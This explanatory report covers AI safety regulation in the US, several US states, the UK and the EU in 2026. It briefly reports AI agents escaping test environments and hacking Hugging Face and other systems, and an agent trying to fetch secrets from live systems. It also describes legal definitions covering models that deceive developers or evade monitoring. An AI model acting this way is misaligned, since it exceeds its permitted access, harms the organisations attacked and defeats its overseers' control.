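The Accord may still leave the public no better informed. The auditors report to the company's own board, and Infosecurity Magazine's account of the four layers includes no duty to publish an audit or give it to the government. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has no penalties for missed deadlines. It also has fewer signatories than the 2023 commitments, and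 Amazon and Microsoft are among those missing.

The Accord had no target dates for two months, until officials and company representatives agreed on several on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

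The meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines make a failure easier to see, because outsiders will soon be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, though they may be unable to judge the audit. The content of the controls is less certain. The White House named cybersecurity and biosecurity among the "critical areas" that companies should monitor, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), but the full definition remains unsettled, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

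The two requests of 2026 differ from each other as much as from the duty that Trump revoked:

| | Biden's order (2023) | June 2026 order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a public compute threshold | Developers whose models pass a classified cyber benchmark | Six companies that signed |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to systems |
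| What the developer does | Reports on training, security and test results | Gives access for up to 30 days | Sets up controls, audits and board oversight |
| Who receives the results | Commerce Department | Federal agencies | The company's board |
| If the developer refuses | It breaches a reporting duty | No penalty | No penalty |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets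 to work* (2026). The task force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027, a day after the last of the Accord's current deadlines.

The task force soon took a firmer position than the Accord. On 9 October it stated that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though this was closer to a demand than a rule. Eight days later Clayton, who leads the task force, still described a reporting process as something to develop, and the group was considering mandatory requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton also insisted that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, publicly rejecting the excuse that an autonomous system acted on its own. A task force cannot create legal liability with such a statement.

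### The argument over binding rules

Officials who oppose binding rules argue mainly that rules would slow American companies down and help China. Sacks called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release, CyberScoop reports. If a developer spends six weeks testing a finished model before releasing it to partners, the government can test it for 30 days during that time without delaying the release, while a 90-day review would delay it by nearly seven weeks. This is a good argument against a long waiting period, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report incidents or publish audits, which need not delay a release.

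Some people outside the administration oppose licensing because they distrust the authority that would issue the licences. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found the implications of a mandatory licence "deeply concerning" and warned against using tests to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports federal scrutiny of AI, feared that officials might press companies to change their products or terms of service to suit the president. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the government's role in choosing trusted partners, according to Tom's Hardware.

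Companies could still face political pressure even though the process is voluntary. A company with large federal contracts may find it hard to refuse a request, and secret criteria make unfair treatment difficult to prove. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might protect companies better than the current arrangement.

Supporters of binding rules do not want safety to depend on whether companies choose to take part. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, asked Congress to make the June order's review mandatory (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). Some developers also think the current measures fall short. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the Accord but called it only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating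 ambition*). Amodei had called that month for a global slowdown in developing advanced models, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to Sputnik. Voluntary promises are poorly suited to a slowdown because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that carry on.

Developers have a commercial interest in their warnings. An expert quoted by Axios thought the leading companies had good reasons to raise the alarm but also an economic incentive to advertise their models' capabilities. The expert saw this as another reason for the government to be able to evaluate models itself. Large companies can also afford an audit more easily than small competitors can.

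Critics have some basis for their view, because the public could not tell whether companies had kept their 2023 commitments. The Accord could have the same weakness unless companies publish their audits.

Several leading American developers agreed to the voluntary approach within months. Sources at top AI companies told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House and that the industry wanted to avoid "more draconian steps". This suggests voluntary cooperation may depend partly on a credible threat of compulsory rules.

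### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Congress could write the task force's demand for incident reports into law, make pre-release testing compulsory or require the White House to publish its framework. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to codify its measures. A law could also define who counts as an independent auditor, which matters more now that six companies have promised to hire one. The bipartisan draft bill under which CAISI would license auditors is one possible model.

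Warner described the June order as a rehash of proposals in Biden's order, in bipartisan legislation and in three years of intelligence authorisation bills passed by the Senate Intelligence Committee. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the subjects of Trump's own legislative plan, unveiled in March, as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. It does not list testing frontier models.

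A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his agreement, so before passing any law, the new majority could seek the unpublished framework and any audits carried out under the Accord.

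## Why do some American states have binding rules when Washington does not?

American states can regulate AI without permission from Congress because the US Constitution leaves them a general power to make laws on matters such as public safety and consumer protection. Federal law can displace a state law (*preemption*), but normally only where Congress has legislated on the subject or authorised an agency to make rules about it. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so California, New York and Illinois have been able to give the largest developers legal duties that resemble what the federal government only requests.

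### Three laws on frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws cover the same companies. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a broadly useful model, including any later fine-tuning. Biden's revoked order had the same main threshold. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

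The laws also define *catastrophic risk* in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover unfair decisions about loans or jobs.

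Under California's law, which the other two follow closely, a large developer must:

- publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased model weights
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state a confidential summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models
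- report critical safety incidents

Each company, rather than the state, decides how much risk is acceptable by setting thresholds in its own framework, and the law requires the company to follow that framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little. However, a company must publish any material change to its safety policy, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, so it can no longer quietly drop a published policy. The 2023 commitments gave the public no such protection.

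The laws differ more in how they are enforced:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
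| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

New York also requires large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the new office's costs. This falls short of a licence because the model does not have to pass a safety test first. The office can add reporting rules, so New York's requirements could grow without a new law.

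The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under these laws.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. An incident also qualifies if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

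In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The hack may not have met SB 53's definition of an incident. The older laws may also offer stronger remedies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

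There is little public evidence yet of how well incident reporting works. California's first annual report on it is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check on whether large developers follow these rules. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require each developer to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety every year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report on whether the company had substantially complied, where it had fallen short and how good its internal controls were. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a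 summary and a redacted copy. The public would learn more than it is likely to from audits under the White House Accord, which go to the company's board.

The audit tests only whether companies comply with their own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a weak framework could pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party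 Oversight*.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Technology companies lobbied hard in Illinois too, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

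### Narrow bans in Texas

Binding state laws do not always require much of developers. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits particular uses of AI. *Patchwork vs Framework*, by Bowen and Lölfing, lists bans on AI meant to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, on AI built to discriminate unlawfully, and on harmful "social scoring" by public bodies. The act does not require developers to publish a safety framework.

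Several of the bans depend on intent, so a tenant-screening tool that rejects far more Black applicants than white ones does not violate them on the basis of that disparity alone. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation.

The law also contains a safe harbour. A company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the NIST framework, or with another recognised framework. Following NIST's voluntary advice therefore has a legal benefit in Texas, though the safe harbour depends more on a company's process than on its results.

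### The fight over preemption

The administration and much of the technology industry want one national standard, and they first tried to get Congress to block state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it.

Trump then used his own powers to issue Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

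An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that, for example, a state was unconstitutionally regulating commerce between states. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts to preempt state laws.

Even so, political pressure may have influenced states before any court ruled. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier-model bill from another Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill used the same thresholds as California's law. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were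 pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination with a narrower one based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had postponed the 2024 law before Trump's order.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. By late November no court had ruled on the Justice Department's lawsuits or the commission's theory.

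The Justice Department has since merged its litigation task force into a new one that deals mainly with criminal and foreign misuse of AI. The new task force has taken over the old one's open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, so states still risk lawsuits.

Proposals in Congress have become less restrictive towards the states. A House draft in June 2026 would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. More than 200 state lawmakers objected. In July the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California,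 New York and Illinois laws.

After the Democrats' election victory in November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. At a debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one.

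### Do the states form a patchwork?

The main argument for preemption is that companies face a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The number of laws gives this some support. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Schruers gives the example of conflicting online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He also argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses.

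CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends much more on assumptions about economic growth than on the cost of complying with different laws.

The patchwork argument is weaker for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Their heaviest duties do not apply to small businesses, and their main definitions are almost identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original lacked "adequate specificity". Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)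 says the Illinois law was modelled on the other two.

Lawyers still disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "essentially a national framework". The laws differ mostly in strictness, so a developer can usually satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule. For example, it could report every incident to each state within 72 hours and publish one framework for all of them. It would still have extra paperwork, and the laws could diverge further if New York uses its power to write new rules.

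The California, New York and Illinois laws clearly fit together. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that they appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set", in which California's law provides transparency, New York's provides incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's provides the audit. But their history suggests that the states copied and adapted one another's work more than they divided it up in advance. California's law already included incident reporting, and both California and New York had considered and dropped audits.

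New York and Illinois have also planned for a federal standard. New York's new office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The engrossed Illinois bill allowed the same substitution for all its requirements, provided that the federal rule also required independent audits.

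## Why has the United Kingdom relied on principles instead of an AI law?

The United Kingdom has passed no law written for developers of frontier models, although Conservative and Labour governments have both accepted that it would probably need one. In 2023 Conservative ministers decided against a law because they thought early legislation would stifle innovation and existing regulators could deal with most uses of AI. Labour promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024 but has not introduced it. In October 2026 ministers instead added powers over AI to a cybersecurity bill, which is still before Parliament.

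### The white paper of March 2023

A white paper is a document in which a British government sets out its policy, often before it legislates. Rishi Sunak's Conservative administration issued the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023. It has five principles for every sector of the economy:

- *Safety, security and robustness.* Systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing risks.
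- *Appropriate transparency and explainability.* People should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
- *Fairness.* Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- *Accountability and governance.* Organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, with clear responsibility at each stage.
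- *Contestability and redress.* Where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

Most of the British principles match the OECD's. The main difference is the last one, which makes the ability to challenge a decision a separate aim, so a clear explanation alone would not satisfy it. The OECD treats that ability as one purpose of transparency.

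The government addressed the principles to regulators and gave companies no new duties. Each regulator would decide what fairness or safety meant in its own field and issue guidance. JD Supra's *The UK's approach to AI* explains that the white paper proposed neither a new AI regulator nor a lead one. A central team in government would monitor how well the system worked. The white paper also avoided a fixed definition of AI. Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* notes that there was no consensus on one.

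Ministers' main stated reason for not legislating was that the approach needed to adapt. The UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) therefore proposed non-statutory principles "in the first instance" and asked regulators to consider lighter options such as guidance. The 2023 white paper also warned that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation", which Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) treated as a summary of the whole policy.

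The government left room for a modest law. According to *Pro-innovation AI regulation proposal zeroes in on tech's unpredictability*, it expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but might drop the idea if regulators managed well without it. The duty, which Parliament has never enacted, would have required regulators to consider the principles when making decisions, but would not have required companies to follow them.

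### How one regulator explains explainability

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, already had guidance on one of the five subjects. In 2020 it published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation an organisation can give someone affected by an AI-assisted decision.

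A bank that has refused a loan could use all six. It could tell the applicant why it refused, in plain language, who is responsible for the system and can review the decision, and what data the model used. It could also explain what it did to make the model's decisions fair, how it checked accuracy and security, and how it monitors the model's effects on people. The ICO expects the bank to choose what to emphasise to suit the setting. An applicant for a small loan probably wants the reasons and a person to contact more than a description of security tests.

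The guidance is advisory, but it is backed by data protection law. If the bank makes a significant decision entirely by machine, the applicant can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A serious breach of the law can cost a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An applicant can therefore have enforceable rights over an AI decision even though the UK has no AI act.

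This example supports the government's claim that existing regulators can do much of the work of regulating AI. It is weaker evidence for the principles themselves, because the ICO's guidance is three years older than the white paper and is based on a different law. It also shows a limit of regulating by sector or subject. The ICO can act on the misuse of personal data, but data protection law does not let it decide whether a developer has adequately tested a new model's hacking ability.

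### The promised law on frontier models

No sector regulator is clearly responsible for a company that trains a general-purpose model, because hospitals, banks and criminals may all use the same model. The Conservative government recognised this difficulty in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, where it examined the case for new responsibilities on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. It concluded that every country would eventually need legislation, once people understood the risks better.

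Labour won the election that July and seemed ready to act sooner. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, it promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But the accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

The government then prioritised growth. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, whose 50 recommendations include more computing power, wider use of AI in public services and yearly reports from regulators on how they have helped AI innovation. Starmer wanted to test and understand AI before regulating it. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill by at least a year to prepare a more comprehensive one. Parliament spent much of that spring arguing about AI and copyright in a bill on data. Mondaq describes that bill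 as the last significant development before 2026, though not an AI regulation bill as such.

The comprehensive bill did not appear either. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that existing expert regulators would regulate AI, drawing on findings from the AI Security Institute (AISI) (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). AISI is a government body that tests advanced models but does not regulate them. When peers returned to the subject in June, Baroness Lloyd of Effra began the government's reply with AI's potential to improve public services and economic growth, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. The main digital-security measure in that year's King's Speech was the cyber bill (FTI Consulting, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026).

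Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, talks about AI risk far more than his predecessor. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards building its own successors, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He has set up and will chair a Cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). But he has not announced a frontier AI bill, and wants other countries to agree on safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

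The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued in the autumn that a bill was unnecessary because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his two reasons: the country lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

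The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law also offers little protection from models built elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in the UK. Neither of Narayan's reasons addresses the more likely danger of a foreign model that people in Britain use or that attacks British systems.

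### What the cyber bill would add

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* calls the country's only cross-sector cyber legislation. The regulations protect essential services, such as energy and health, and some digital services. The bill would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT.

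It would also tighten the rules on reporting attacks. A data centre operator would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours of discovering it. The operator would then have to tell the customers the incident had probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

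None of this was specific to AI. That changed after AI agents from American companies escaped from tests over the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore using the bill to protect essential services from autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could report near misses, and Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

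In the ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the announcement committed ministers to little because it contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also said incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services, and not to the companies whose models caused the incidents.

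A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment that partly answered her. It would help officials find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation, which ministers write using powers granted by an act, would follow after consultation with industry, so developers would not know their obligations immediately after the bill passed.

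Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and punish refusal. The clause would reach foreign developers through their customers. If a British energy company relied on an American model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier".

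In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a narrower clause that lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller's firm, HelmGuard, once caught an AI agent trying to fetch secrets from the firm's live systems. The bill would not have required a report, because the firm's defences stopped the agent.

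Neither writer is neutral, since Smith opposes the clause and Miller's company works in security and might benefit from stricter monitoring. Their accounts are compatible if the powers are broad but apply only after an agent has gone out of control. Much would then depend on the secondary legislation, and Smith fairly complains that ministers introduced such a power at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

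The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. The bill returns to the Lords on 7 December and is not yet law.

### The kill switch and the superintelligence ban

Some MPs and peers wanted powers to stop a dangerous system as well as investigate it. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed what became known as the "kill switch". His amendment would have let ministers give themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency.

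The MPs' "kill switch" plan would have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Ministers would have given as much notice as possible, and an operator could have challenged the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the plan, including Conservative and Labour members. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar amendment in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

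In early September the government was exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). But it rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office argued to the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the same systems in other countries (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). As of early December, there were no reports that Parliament had adopted either version.

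The government is right that switching off a British data centre would not stop a model running in Texas. But ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposal, was also thinking of a more limited case, where someone uses a data centre in Britain to launch attacks. A shutdown could help in that case. It would also cut off all the data centre's other customers, which is a good reason for the notice and the right of appeal.

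Sobel's second proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, goes further. The bill, which ControlAI drafted and he introduced in September, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. So that officials don't have to wait until a system has been shown to meet this definition, the bill would also have them monitor and restrict "precursors".

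ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill* lists four abilities that ministers would have to treat as precursors: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. The first covers independently gaining unauthorised access to networks, which OpenAI's agents did in July. The bill might therefore restrict existing models straight away, as well as banning a hypothetical technology, though supporters may intend this.

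The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its purpose, on 13 November. It is a private member's bill, which means a backbencher introduced it rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law, and according to Mondaq, this one was unlikely to progress much further without government support.

### Ten gaps in the British approach

On 18 November a cross-party committee of 11 MPs published the most detailed official criticism so far. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but stresses that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn about an incident. It identifies ten gaps:

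1. *Acceptable risk.* The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk it will accept.
2. *Model access.* The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model.
3. *Verification.* Nobody independent has to check a developer's safety claims.
4. *Internal use.* Controls on training, containment and a company's use of its own unreleased models are insufficient.
5. *Evidence before release.* Developers do not have to produce proof of safety first.
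6. *Incident reporting.* Developers have no general duty to report incidents.
7. *Power to stop.* The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. *Irreversible release.* Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can undo, such as the publication of model weights.
9. *Liability and redress.* People whom AI harms lack adequate remedies.
10. *Whistleblowers.* Employees who raise the alarm need better protection.

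The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois at least partly address several of these gaps, including those on incident reporting and verification. OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore disclose more information about catastrophic risk to California's government than to the UK government.

The committee recommends five approaches that should work together, because it does not think one new law would be enough. Parliament would pass targeted rules for known risks, which give companies more certainty, and would place a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which can cover dangers that lawmakers have not foreseen. A framework of digital rights would give people protections and remedies, and criminal law would punish those who misuse models. The fifth approach is international action, including a convention on AI safety, because American and Chinese companies beyond the UK's jurisdiction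 build most of the leading models.

The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so a reply would be due around 18 January 2027. Burnham's speech on 30 November suggests the government and the committee may agree on two measures. He wanted developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risk, which would address two of the gaps the committee identified. But he proposed these as terms for an international agreement, whereas the committee wants domestic measures in the short and medium term.

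### The case for waiting, and against it

Regulation by sector still makes sense for many uses of AI. A tool that reads scans and a model that scores borrowers fail in different ways, and the regulators for medicine and finance know more about those failures than a new AI agency would. They can also revise guidance faster than Parliament can amend an act. The UK government argued in 2024 that this "agile, sector-based approach" had let regulators tailor their measures to each part of the economy.

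Critics say the principles-based approach leaves too much uncovered. Lord Birt wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the cyber bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Holmes has long proposed a single AI regulator. The government rejects that idea, and a new body might well duplicate what the ICO and others already do. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI bill because of the scale of the threat AI poses to human rights.

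The drawbacks of regulation matter more to a country that depends on foreign models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. British companies need the best models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. If new legal duties led American developers to release models later in Britain, its cyber defences could suffer.

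The figures are consistent with stricter rules causing more delay, but they do not prove it. The UK had a 7% rate without any AI act, so other laws or commercial decisions must explain at least some of the delay. Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee early access, since Anthropic did not submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to AISI for testing before release. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, suggested to ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The government's own amendment weakens the argument that British law cannot reach foreign developers, since it may reach them through their customers.

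Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. A bill announced then could take many months to pass, and secondary legislation would take more time. But ministers can introduce a bill that no King's Speech has mentioned, so Burnham does not have to wait for the next one.

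## What does the European Union require that the US and UK do not?

The European Union has a general AI law, while British ministers have put one off and the US Congress has not passed one. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed duties for others, and requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to demand access to a model and require its withdrawal. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, a large part of the Act, until December 2027 at the earliest.

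The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It also covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, although developers of the most capable models must still assess the risks that arise from development.

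The EU has one set of rules for AI systems, based on what people use them for, and another for general-purpose models, based mainly on how capable they are. A company that develops a model and sells a chatbot built on it has to follow both.

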